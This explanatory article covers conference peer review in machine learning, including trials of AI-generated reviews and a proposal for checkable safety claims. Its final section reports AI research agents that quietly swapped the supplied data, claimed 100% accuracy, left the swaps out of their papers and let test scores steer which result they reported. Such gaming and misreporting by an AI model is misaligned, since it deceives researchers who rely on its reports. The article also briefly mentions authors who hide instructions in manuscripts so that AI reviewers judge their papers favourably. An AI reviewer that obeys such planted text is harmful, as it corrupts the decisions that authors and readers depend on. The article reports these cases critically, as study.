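NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The two committees disagreed on 23.0% of them and each accepted about 22.7%, so each committee again rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, compared with 77% for a lottery. Submissions had grown more than fivefold since 2014, from 1,678 to 9,122, but decisions had become no more arbitrary. That may not hold today, because NeurIPS submissions have more than doubled since 2021 and AI tools have changed what people submit.

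The committees agreed more often on which papers to reject than on which to accept. When one committee rejected a paper in 2014, the other did too about 82% of the time. Cortes and Lawrence reanalyzed the data in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) and found that reviewers' scores correlated with later citations for rejected papers but not for accepted ones. They concluded that the process could identify poor papers well but was bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but this conclusion is consistent with the committees' higher agreement on rejections.

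### The same score in different fields

Some of the inconsistency may arise because reviewers in different fields mean different things by the same score. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, sorted 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 by topic and compared papers with nearly the same average score. Of papers scoring about 5, ICLR accepted 52.6% in the five most successful topics and 6.6% in the five least successful.

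Xu and colleagues warn that this is the largest ratio they found and not a typical one. It also combines six years of data. The score a paper needed for acceptance fell in many areas over that period, so the comparison favors topics that became popular recently. In 2026 alone, the median gap in acceptance rate between two topics at the same score was 6.2 percentage points. Luck could account for much of that, because two topics with 50 papers each and the same 30% chance of acceptance would typically differ by about 6 points.

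A test on all the topics together gives better evidence. Knowing a paper's topic improved predictions of acceptance even after the team accounted for the paper's score and year (p = 0.005, or 0.018 after allowing for papers that belonged to several topics). So the effect is probably real but much smaller than eightfold.

If reviewers in one field are harsh, an area chair who knows this should accept papers with lower scores. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that area chairs may be making this correction, but object that nobody records such adjustments, so outsiders can't tell a sensible correction from a prejudice. They want conferences to publish acceptance rates by topic and score. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* describes a simpler measure tried in 2026, an effort to give each area chair papers from a single subject, which makes the papers easier to compare.

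### Asking authors to rank their own papers

Authors know things about their papers that reviewers don't, including which ones they think are best, but they also have good reason to lie. The statistician Weijie Su devised the Isotonic Mechanism, which asks authors only to rank their own papers and then changes the reviewers' scores as little as possible to fit that ranking.

Number an author's papers from best to worst according to the author, and let $y_i$ be the average review score of paper $i$. The adjusted scores $r_i$ are the solution to

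$$\min_{r_1,\dots,r_n}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-r_i)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad r_1\ge r_2\ge\dots\ge r_n$$

Suppose an author ranks three papers A, B and C, from best to worst, and the reviewers give them 5, 7 and 3. The scores for A and B contradict the ranking, so the procedure replaces both with their average, and the adjusted scores are 6, 6 and 3. If the reviewers had given 7, 5 and 3, the scores would stay the same. For a paper with several authors, the conference averages the adjusted scores that each author's ranking produces.

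Su proved that honesty is an author's best policy if the author knows the true order of the papers and the reviewers' errors follow the same pattern for every paper. The author's total benefit must also be a sum over papers, in which each extra point is worth at least as much as the one before (a convex function of the score). Such an author would rather have an 8 and a 4 than two 6s. Averaging is therefore bad for the author, who can best avoid it by submitting the order that the reviewers are most likely to agree with, which is the true one.

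The condition about benefit is the doubtful one. Suppose a conference accepts every paper that scores at least 6, and an author who wants as many acceptances as possible expects scores of 8, 5 and 3. If the author ranks the papers honestly, the scores stay the same and one paper is accepted. If the author claims that the second paper is better than the first, the procedure averages their scores to 6.5 each and both are accepted. Authors could also favour a paper by a student who needs a job. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rejoinder*, take these objections seriously and note that authors could learn over several conferences how to exploit the system.

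At ICML 2023 the team collected 1,342 rankings covering 2,592 submissions. The rankings had no effect on decisions, so nobody had a reason to lie. No one can observe a paper's true quality, so the team measured how close the scores came to the average expected from reviewers in general.

| Author's submissions | Error of raw scores | Error after adjustment | Error when ranking within topics |
|---|---|---|---|
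| 2 | 2.55 | 2.17 | 2.10 |
| 17 (two authors only) | 2.16 | 1.00 | 1.35 |

The adjustment helped people with many papers most, which could be unfair to junior researchers. Splitting each long list by topic and applying the procedure to each topic separately made the benefits more even and reduced the mean squared error by about 21% overall. If reviewers' errors are independent, a conference would get about the same reduction by going from four reviewers per paper to five. That is worth a few minutes of an author's time, although the procedure can't correct a prejudice that most reviewers share.

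At ICML 2023, 24.3% of authors had two or more papers to rank, but 77% of submissions had at least one such author. Su and colleagues mainly want to use the adjusted scores to show area chairs which papers need another look. This gives authors less to gain from lying in their rankings than automatic acceptance would. ICML 2026 used adjusted scores in its decisions for the first time, as part of a randomised experiment. Two of the researchers behind the method hold official roles at the conference, so it would be useful for others to analyse the results.

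### Credits for reviewers

Publishing a paper can help a researcher get a job, but reviewing one carefully brings almost no reward. Zhong proposes a currency, OpenReview Points, that researchers could use at all the main conferences. An ordinary review might earn 1 point, an emergency review 2, and recognition as an outstanding reviewer 3 more. Researchers could spend 5 points to skip a reviewing duty, 50 to get an additional expert reviewer for a disputed paper, or 100 to get free conference registration.

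At about four reviews per conference, a person would have to review for 12 conferences to earn enough points for that additional expert. The point values are only examples. The expert would receive the 50 points, and hardly anyone currently gets a comparable reward for reading a difficult paper closely.

Farooq and Iqbal would make authors pay credits to submit, at a price that changes monthly:

$$p_{t+1}=p_t+\gamma\,(D_t-S_t)$$

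Here $p_t$ is the current price, $D_t$ is the recent volume of submissions, $S_t$ is the volume reviewers can handle, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly the price changes. If submitting costs 10 credits, submissions exceed capacity by 2,000 and $\gamma$ is 0.001, the price rises to 12. The price has upper and lower limits, and newcomers start with some free credits. Charging credits would discourage people from repeatedly resubmitting a weak paper, which per-author quotas hardly do.

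Both schemes are still proposals. Farooq and Iqbal planned a randomised trial at a software engineering workshop in 2026–27, with credits in only some areas of the committee. Conferences have more experience with punishment. In 2025 the computer vision conference CVPR rejected 19 papers it would otherwise have accepted, because reviewers among their authors had neglected their duties or written extremely poor reviews. NeurIPS threatened area chairs with the same penalty in 2026. Zhong points out that organisers can use such a harsh penalty only in flagrant cases, and that most bad reviews are merely lazy or mistaken. A points system would allow smaller penalties for those reviews.

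Someone would still have to decide which reviews deserve a fine. Farooq and Iqbal suggest combining authors' ratings, agreement with senior reviewers, and a measure of how specific the review is. But authors tend to give higher ratings to reviewers who liked their paper, a reviewer can agree with the others by copying them, and AI systems can easily write comments that sound specific. Credits would probably work best for punctuality, which a conference can measure without judging anyone's opinion. Credits might also help recruit good reviewers who currently stay away.

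### Checking a review before it counts

A single reviewer can have a lot of influence. If three reviewers give a paper 6 and a fourth gives it 2, the average falls from 6 to 5. In Xu and colleagues' data, ICLR accepted 73.5% of papers scoring about 6 but only 29.6% of those scoring about 5. An area chair may notice that the fourth review is unreasonable, but perhaps only after the low average has influenced their view of the paper.

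*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a second person or an AI system check a reviewer's important judgements before the area chair relies on them. The reviewer who criticises a paper would no longer decide alone how much the criticism counts. The check would cover whether the evidence supports the objection, whether the reviewer has understood the paper, and whether the flaw is serious enough to justify the score. Others could also challenge the judgement, and the conference would keep a record of any judgement that influenced a decision and later turned out to be unfounded.

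The team tried a version in which people and AI systems check each other. On one track, an AI system writes a critique without a score, and people note where they agree or disagree and what it missed. On the other, people write the critiques, and an AI system looks for weak arguments and assigns each critique the score that fits it best. The area chair decides after seeing the results of both tracks.

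The trial involved one borderline paper, four people supervising the AI critique and one area chair. All four supervisors found the work easier than ordinary reviewing, and the AI system found reviews whose scores did not match their reasoning. The area chair found the decision neither easier nor harder. A trial on one paper can show only that the procedure is feasible, and Wang and colleagues claim no more than that.

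The supervisors' answers are also less encouraging than they sound, because only two of the four chose to consult the paper, and someone who reads only the review is unlikely to notice what it left out. At 20 minutes each, second checks on all of ICLR 2026's reviews would have taken about 25,000 hours. The team therefore suggests starting with reviews that clearly recommend accepting or rejecting a paper, since these do the most damage when they are unfounded.

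A second check can catch a reviewer's misreading of a table, but it can't settle whether a result is important. Wang and colleagues themselves class novelty and importance as impossible to verify when the committee decides. Some of the disagreement that NeurIPS measured must be about these judgments, so checking would not remove it.

### The case for keeping formal review

Some researchers would prefer to drop conference review and let readers judge papers by signs of popularity, such as attention on social media or stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The leading AI companies already publish without waiting for review, and good reviewers are becoming scarce. Su and colleagues reply that readers need a filter more than ever when there are too many papers to read, and that the average reader can't judge each one.

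In a 2014 NeurIPS experiment, two committees reviewed the same papers. A paper that one committee accepted had about a 50% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with about 17% for a paper that the first committee rejected. A single acceptance is therefore weak evidence of quality, and universities that hire on the strength of one are making a mistake. But because papers accepted by one committee were nearly three times as likely to be accepted by the other, the filter is still useful to a reader choosing among 20,000 papers.

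ICLR's organisers point out that outsiders also need some sign of which findings to trust. Popularity is a poor sign because it depends partly on how well known the authors are. ICLR reviewers don't officially know who wrote a paper, and they have to read it even if its authors are unknown. Students without a famous supervisor or a large following would lose the most if conferences gave up this kind of review.

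## AI systems as reviewers

Conferences are short of experienced reviewers, and an AI system can write a review in minutes. Many reviewers already use one, whether or not the rules allow it. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that detection software classified 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated.

To test whether allowing LLMs changes reviews, ICML 2026 randomly assigned some reviewers to a rule that banned them and others to a rule that allowed limited use. According to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), the choice of rule had almost no effect on scores or decisions, although reviews under the permissive rule were 5.5–7% longer. But in an anonymous survey, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted using an LLM, so LLM use in the two groups probably differed less than the rules did. The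 conference also rejected 497 papers after catching reviewers breaking a ban they had agreed to.

AI systems can do four jobs in peer review: check a manuscript for errors, comment on a human's review, write a complete review, or decide whether to accept the paper. Mistakes are more harmful in some of these jobs than in others, since an author can ignore a false alarm about an equation but not a rejection. In large trials, AI systems commented on reviews at ICLR 2025 and wrote reviews at AAAI-26, but people still decided which papers to accept.

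### Comments on human reviews

Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, describe the system that ICLR used to check reviews for three faults: vague criticism, questions that the submission already answered, and unprofessional remarks. The system did not suggest new criticisms of the submission.

An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each read the paper and the review and drafted suggestions. A third call to the model merged the two lists, a fourth removed suggestions that were wrong or petty, and a fifth formatted the rest. Automatic tests then checked, for example, that the suggestions did more than repeat the reviewer's words. If the suggestions failed twice, the reviewer received none. The process took about a minute and cost about 50 cents per review. Only the reviewer and the programme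 chairs saw the suggestions, and the reviewer could ignore them.

The team selected 22,467 of the 44,831 reviews at random, and 18,946 of those received suggestions. The system classified most of the others as needing none. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received suggestions, compared with 9.4% of the reviews in the control group.

Two AI researchers, who did not know which version was which, preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases. The team picked these cases from reviewers who adopted most of their suggestions, so the result shows what happens when reviewers take the advice. Overall, reviewers adopted only about 18% of suggestions.

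The system seldom pointed out misunderstandings, because the team required it to be certain and to quote the relevant passage. Even when it did, a reviewer might not concede the point. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Meta's Llama, but when the system pointed to the paper's results for Llama 2, the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead.

ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for automatic comments and 30.8% of papers with none, a difference that was not statistically significant. The comments made some reviews more specific, but there is no sign that they helped the conference choose better papers.

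### How AAAI-26 produced a full review

AAAI went further at its 2026 conference. Each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review received one AI review, labelled as such, as well as at least two human reviews. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, explain that simply asking a model for a review gives poor results, so they divided the work into steps:

1. Software converts the PDF into text with marked-up equations and tables. The model gets both versions, with instructions on when to rely on which.
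2. The model goes through the paper five times, looking at how it frames the problem, its presentation, its experiments, its correctness and its significance. It can run Python code to test mathematics and experiments, and search the web for related published work.
3. It combines its findings into a draft with a synopsis, strengths, weaknesses and references.
4. It checks the draft for unsupported claims and conflicts with the paper, then rewrites it.
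5. A further automatic check looks for problems such as text that reveals an author's identity, and a person inspects the results.

The AI reviews contain no scores or recommendations, but senior committee members could use them when deciding which papers to drop after the first phase. Authors could reply only if their paper passed that phase. Producing all the reviews took less than a day and cost less than a dollar per paper, which OpenAI covered by donating the use of its models.

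The team then asked authors and committee members to rate reviews, and received 5,834 responses. On a five-point scale, AI reviews scored higher than human ones on six of nine criteria. Their biggest lead, 0.67 points, was for identifying technical errors. They did worse on the other three: overemphasising minor issues, making technical errors and giving unhelpful suggestions. Of the committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found something a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper.

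Ratings like these are a weak test of accuracy. People chose whether to respond, and authors supplied about two-thirds of the ratings of human reviews but less than a third of the ratings of AI reviews. Authors also preferred AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, possibly because authors mind criticism less when it comes without a score.

A test with planted weaknesses avoids this problem. The team used an AI model to insert 783 of them into papers from the previous year's conference. The full system caught 63.9%, compared with 42.9% for a single request to the model. It was best on correctness, at 76.4%, and worst on significance, at 44.8%. The model had found 53.2% of the significance weaknesses while looking specifically at significance, but some were left out of the final review. Poor judgment of novelty and importance was also survey respondents' most common complaint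 about AI reviews.

### Checking a paper for errors

How well an AI system finds errors depends heavily on which model it uses. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) took 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning preprints, all newer than the models' training data, and had AI systems insert 357 errors. These included errors in the mathematics, the numbers and the claims about earlier work, as well as general faults ranging from a typo to an abstract that contradicted the results. Twelve systems reviewed the altered papers, and a panel of three models from different companies judged which errors each review had caught.

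| System | Instructions | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | One sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Detailed | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One sentence | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Detailed | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One sentence | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Detailed | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7 with tools) | One sentence | 28.8% | 34.4% |
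| Claude Code (Opus 4.7 with tools) | Detailed | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| Skepthical (the team's own system) | Built in | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | Its own template | 1.1% | 1.7% |

GPT-5.5 found more than five times as many errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro when both were given the same one-sentence request for a referee report. So a journal that says only that "AI" checked a paper tells readers very little about how thorough the check was. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, found almost no errors, presumably because it had learned what reviews look like but not how to check papers.

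The wording of the request mattered nearly as much as the model. Claude Code can run programs and download papers, but with a one-sentence request it did worse than the same model without those tools. With 978 lines of instructions on what to check, it found about twice as many errors. Given the long instructions in the astrophysics test, it wrote 21 substantial programs to check calculations, compared with none for the one-sentence request. Longer instructions were not always better, since a condensed version raised GPT-5.5's result in astrophysics to 68.9%, which left Skepthical with no significant lead.

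Skepthical's main advantage was in catching citation errors. It has to read the cited papers, and in astrophysics it caught 46.7% of these errors, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. Claude Code could have looked up the same papers but never did. Skepthical had no such lead in machine learning, probably because the models had already learned that literature in training.

For most systems, fewer than 10% of criticisms of unaltered papers were clearly wrong. Objections to the mathematics were much less reliable. The team judged 30% of them false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, but it used Skepthical's own mathematics component to do so, which may have favoured Skepthical.

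Results were similar for psychology papers. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten of them. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. From one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statements about preregistration (publishing a study's plan in advance) and about whether the paper reported every measure taken, both of which a good referee would ask about.

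Human reviewers at the *BMJ* found about 30% of the major errors planted in the papers they reviewed, but those papers and errors were too different from Litvak's for a direct comparison. Litvak also did not count false alarms, and the systems that caught more errors generally made more comments. GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning made 704 comments on ten papers and caught 66 errors. Some of the other comments may have been right, since the original papers had faults of their own, but someone would have to read them all to find out.

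### Comparisons with human experts

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, Harvard University, 2026) compared AI reviews with unusually good human ones. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on academics' drafts before submission to a journal. The experts do not see the authors' names and must read the whole paper. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

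The study covered 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript twice, once with the instructions rapidPeer gives its experts and once with web access and a prompt written for the model.

The main judge was another AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. For each paper, it first identified which of seven areas applied, such as theory, methods and the use of sources. It then ranked the human and AI reviews overall and in each area, and rated each review from 0 to 10. AI judges can favour whichever text comes first, so GPT-5.5 compared every pair in both orders, and a review won only if it ranked higher both times. King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, depending on the comparison.

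Three former journal editors also judged ten of the pairs, without knowing that one review in each pair came from an AI model. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that they chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. The AI reviews cited no invented sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human rate. The judges still preferred the AI reviews when the researchers rewrote the human reviews in the model's style, so they were not just responding to smoother prose.

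"Better" in this study mostly means that a judge preferred one text to the other. GPT-5.5 made its overall ranking without seeing the paper, so a confident but mistaken review could have won. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a later check in which GPT-5.5 had the paper and still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs. King and Worthington did not measure whether the reviews led authors to write better papers.

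Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, collects other researchers' objections that nearly all the papers were quantitative, that an AI model had generated the criteria, and that the editors may not have known the papers' subjects. The last seems the most serious, because the editors were the only human judges, and someone outside a field may prefer the more thorough review without noticing that its advice is wrong. Ten pairs are also very few. Still, 26 of 30 is a lopsided result, and Erz agrees that LLMs are excellent at reviewing papers.

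Earlier comparisons of human and AI reviews gave conflicting results. For 119 manuscripts at the journal *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which ones an AI system had written, and they scored the AI reviews higher than the human ones on five of seven criteria.

In a larger study from May 2026, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues had 45 specialist scientists spend 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists decided whether each criticism was correct and, if so, whether it was significant and then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. On a combined measure, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and the top-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. Claude Opus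 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as the top-rated human.

The AI reviewers had one advantage because their instructions limited them to five criticisms per paper, so they could leave out their weaker ones. Human reviews contained a median of seven. Carnegie Mellon University reports on the project's website that when whole reviews were compared, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top human on 48.6% of papers. The AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the top human, mostly from not knowing a subfield's conventions, losing track of long supplements or inflating minor issues.

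### Many reviewers with the same blind spots

One reason to ask three people to review a paper is that they notice different things. Kim and colleagues found that the criticisms of two human reviewers overlapped by 3%, while those of two AI reviewers overlapped by 21%.

Baumann and colleagues found the same tendency by converting reviews into lists of numbers representing their content and measuring how similar the lists were. On 60 ICLR papers, AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.88, where 1 is the maximum, compared with 0.81 for human reviews. AI reviews of different papers also resembled each other. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in reviews of 21.7% of the papers, whereas the human reviewers' most common phrases appeared for fewer than 1%.

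Combining different models helps, but less than it would if they missed errors independently. In Litvak's test, eleven systems together found 93 of 100 errors, and all of them missed the other seven. If their misses had been independent, the chance of all eleven missing a particular error would have been about 1 in 6,500.

People who work from the same AI review may also agree with each other more. In the one-paper trial by Wang and colleagues, the four people supervising the AI critique gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original ICLR reviewers gave it 3, 6, 6 and 8. If this happens generally, an area chair would see a consensus that reflects only one opinion.

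The same model can also give different scores to the same paper. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes a University of Auckland study in which even the most consistent model gave identical scores in all ten attempts for only 56.5% of papers. Ten identical scores is a strict requirement, and small changes matter only for papers near the borderline, but large conferences have thousands of those.

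### When authors write for the AI reviewer

Some authors hide instructions in their manuscripts that tell an AI reviewer to be favourable. Most conferences forbid this and reject the papers when they discover it. This kind of manipulation is easier to deal with than other kinds because the hidden text is proof of the offence.

Polishing a paper with AI is harder to police. Authors may use AI to improve their writing, so no current conference rule forbids it. When Baumann and colleagues had an AI model rewrite papers without improving the science, the scores from AI reviewers rose by 0.45 points on average. The rewritten papers also became more alike.

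Reviewers have always relied partly on visible signs of quality. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) argues that they took clear prose as a sign of clear thinking and a long description as a sign of thorough work. This was reasonable while good writing took months of effort. Now anyone can produce it on demand, so it no longer separates good papers from bad ones. Kostakos wants reviewers to mostly ignore the writing. That would be difficult when they have only the manuscript, and a confusing description is sometimes the first sign that a method is poorly thought out.

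An AI reviewer's verdict could lose its value in the same way. Turner quotes one of King and Worthington's proposals, that journals publish an official review prompt. Authors would run it on their own papers, revise, and submit the last AI review with a letter explaining where they disagree. An author who does this twenty times will get a clean report. Much of the benefit may be real, because the only honest way to resolve a complaint about a wrong equation is to correct the equation. But an author can answer a complaint that the paper's contribution seems modest by describing it in stronger terms. Under the proposal, the editor would also see a second AI review, from a prompt that the journal keeps secret. This makes the system harder to exploit, though authors could still learn what AI reviewers tend to rate highly.

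### The weak human baseline

Baumann and colleagues conclude that today's AI systems should not write reviews of papers. They argue that an automated system must at least preserve the variety of expert opinion and resist manipulation, and that current ones do neither. Even if a system did both, it would still be unclear who is responsible for its mistakes and how to tell whether it had improved the outcome. They want researchers to test particular tools on particular tasks before conferences adopt them.

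The usual reply is that human review is not very good either. Paul Bloom, who edits *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, thinks the fair comparison is with the median reviewer, who is tired, overworked and unpaid. Two NeurIPS committees each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Journals adopted human review without first requiring it to pass Baumann and colleagues' two tests. If Kostakos is right about prose, human review would have had trouble passing the second.

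Baumann and colleagues also have evidence in favour of human reviewers. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected ICLR paper, human scores rank the accepted one higher about 82% of the time, compared with only about 71% for scores from AI-generated reviews. This evidence is weaker than it looks because area chairs rely heavily on human scores when they decide, and they may have discounted reviews that seemed AI-written. Human scores would therefore predict decisions well even if they were a poor measure of quality.

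The poor quality of much human review is a good argument for adding an AI review to the human ones, as AAAI did, because an extra review that catches different errors is worth a dollar. It is a weaker argument for replacing human reviewers. A person with an unreasonable bias against some method typically harms a handful of papers, but a model with the same bias could harm every paper on that method at the conference, and probably at the next one too. Before replacing people, a conference should want evidence about the whole panel and the decisions it produces, which comparisons between individual reviews cannot provide.

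### Improving a paper and answering for a decision

Reviewers for rapidPeer are instructed to help the author and not to focus on whether the paper suits a particular journal, so King and Worthington tested advice to authors. The AI reviews did very well. Turner, who had earlier argued for using AI only as a quality check, now thinks that limit may have been too conservative. He still wants an accountable editor to decide what to publish, because someone should have to defend the judgement of whether a paper deserves a field's attention.

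Some organisations already limit the role of AI in reviewing, but their limits differ. CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction, is trying out several AI tools for its 2027 meeting, but Cox, Tang and colleagues (2026) stress in *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process* that people remain responsible. PREreview, a site where researchers review preprints, is stricter and expects people to write all the reviews. Sansing (2026) explains this expectation in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews*, after PREreview found some reviews that seemed to be undeclared AI work and some reviewers who published several AI-assisted reviews in quick succession.

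Keeping a person in charge achieves little if that person approves whatever the AI system recommends. An accountable editor needs the time and knowledge to overrule an AI review, and must be willing to give the author reasons. Editors at conferences with 20,000 submissions lack that time and knowledge, so they will be the most tempted to let the AI review decide, and their decisions will be the hardest to check.

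Bloom once gave Claude a paper he had already submitted to a leading cognitive science journal. Claude recommended rejection and asked for two more studies, and Bloom wished he had consulted it before submitting. As the author, he was free to ignore the advice. If the journal had rejected the paper on the same advice, an editor would have had to explain why those two studies were necessary.

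## Making a laboratory's published claims checkable

Reviewers, whether human or AI, can check only what authors give them. A company that publishes a claim about its model often leaves out details needed to test it.

### Making a vague claim precise

Suppose a company announces that its new model "reliably refuses to help with cyberattacks". Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, lists three questions to ask about such a claim: what exactly is the company claiming, what did it test, and does the test support the claim? The announcement fails on the first question, since "reliably" could mean 80% of the time or 99.99%. An outsider could check this invented version:

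| What a reader needs | Checkable version of the claim |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | The version released on 3 March, with the safety filters that customers get |
| Prompts | 500 requests for help with cyberattacks, all of them public |
| Tools | The model can run code but cannot search the web |
| Scoring | A second AI model marks the answers using public instructions, and two people re-mark 100 of them |
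| Number of runs | The company makes each request once |
| Result and uncertainty | 470 refusals, or 94%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 92% to 96% |
| Threshold | The company will not release a model that refuses less than 90% of the requests |

The interval comes from the usual approximation for a proportion:

$$0.94 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.94\times 0.06}{500}}$$

The whole interval lies above 90%, so the result supports release under the company's own rule. If the threshold were 95%, the test would be too small to show whether the true rate was above it. The interval accounts only for chance in the choice of 500 requests of this kind, not for the other kinds that real attackers will think of.

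Other rows of the table can change the conclusion just as much. If each attempt has an independent 6% chance of success, an attacker who makes the same request ten times has a $1-0.94^{10}$, or about 46%, chance of succeeding at least once. If the marking model misses one harmful answer in five, the true refusal rate is closer to 92.5%. The exact version matters too, since DeepSeek-R1 was far easier to jailbreak without the company's filter.

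### How many published claims pass

In *From Claim to Check* (ICML 2026), Chaudhury took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers and asked whether a reader could verify each one using only what the developer had released with it. Scored with a six-field rubric for reproducibility, only 13 of the claims (21%) were directly verifiable. The main causes of failure were ambiguous wording, such as "reliably", incomplete descriptions of the test, and lack of access to the setting in which the developer ran it.

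This was a proof of concept, and it covered so few claims that the true figure could easily be 15% or 30%. The other 79% of claims may be true, but readers have to take the developer's word for them.

Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, graded a larger set of 412 claims from 68 model cards (short documents describing a model) on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that tests language models. Mahule rated 38.1% of the claims as well supported, but only 26.3% of the safety claims. The overall figure may be higher than Chaudhury's because a document can support a claim fairly well without giving readers everything they need to repeat the test. The poor result for safety claims is more worrying because companies use these claims to justify releasing models.

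### A proposed rule for NeurIPS

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, May 2026) proposes that the conference require more evidence from papers that call a frontier model safe enough, below a danger threshold or fit for release. A paper that reports a test score would be affected only if it used the score to argue for such a conclusion.

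The rule would cover models trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. It would also cover any paper that reports tests of certain dangerous abilities, such as autonomous hacking or help with biological weapons, regardless of the model's size or the test results. Otherwise a company could escape the rule by training a small but dangerous model or playing down its results.

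Authors would submit a "claim inventory" listing each safety claim, the materials needed to evaluate it and the main uncertainties. For each claim they would state which version of the model they tested, whether they tested it offline or in live use, and which safeguards were running. They would also have to give confidence intervals for numerical claims. These requirements cover most of the rows in the cyberattack example. How much of the material authors must share would depend on how dangerous it is:

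| Tier | When it applies | What authors supply | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release would not materially increase risk | Prompts, code, scoring rules, data or substitutes, and the model version | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | Release would be risky, but confidential review is possible | Private access for a panel or approved auditors, and a public summary that justifies each redaction | Strong but qualified conclusions |
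| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | A public explanation of why not | Background only, never a claim that the model is safe enough to release |

The restricted tier is the best part of the proposal. A company could keep its most dangerous tests secret, but it could not cite them as proof of safety. In an example invented by Vishwarupe and colleagues, a company could mention that 90 days of monitoring showed no increase in incidents, but could not use this to justify the release.

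For the controlled tier, NeurIPS would appoint a panel of five to seven people from universities and government AI safety institutes. Anyone who had worked with the authors in the previous five years would have to step aside. The conference has no secure facilities, so government institutes or independent evaluators would host the material. In its pilot, the panel would take at most five papers per conference. Authors who chose a tier without good reason would first have to revise the paper, and those who claimed the controlled tier in bad faith would face rejection without review. In the first year, NeurIPS would need no panel because it would add only the inventory and a few questions to its existing checklist.

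One objection is that developers would publish elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit important work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it a legitimacy that a company website does not. They add that if a company will not show its evidence even to a confidential panel, readers can consider that refusal when judging the claim.

The first reply seems weak. Companies mostly justify their releases in system cards and risk reports, which they do not submit to conferences. The rule would therefore mainly affect academics and company researchers who want a conference publication. It might also discourage companies from submitting some papers to the only outside review those papers would have had.

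Still, the format could spread even where no conference can reject papers. NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, and other major conferences later adopted it. A company could attach a claim inventory to a system card now, and readers could then see which claims it had left out.

### When the paper is not enough

Even a detailed inventory is the authors' own account of what they did. Relying on that account is a particular problem when an AI system does the research, because the person who submits the paper may not know what happened.

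Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which run experiments and write papers about them. They gave both systems a new kind of puzzle, in which a hidden rule determines the correct label for a string of coloured shapes. The systems' underlying models could not have seen the answers in training.

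In one experiment with The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory, the team secretly gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label. A method that learns the real rule can then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had looked at the test answers. Neither system looked at them. But in five of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had generated itself, and in three of those runs it reported 100% accuracy. Agent Laboratory made similar swaps in two of its 20 runs and did not mention them in its papers. The AI Scientist v2 also sometimes left its swaps out of its papers.

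Both systems also let test results influence which experiment they report. The team reversed the test scores of five finished experiments, so that the one with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that experiment in 200 trials with the original scores, but chose it in 49% of trials after the reversal. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1% to 10%.

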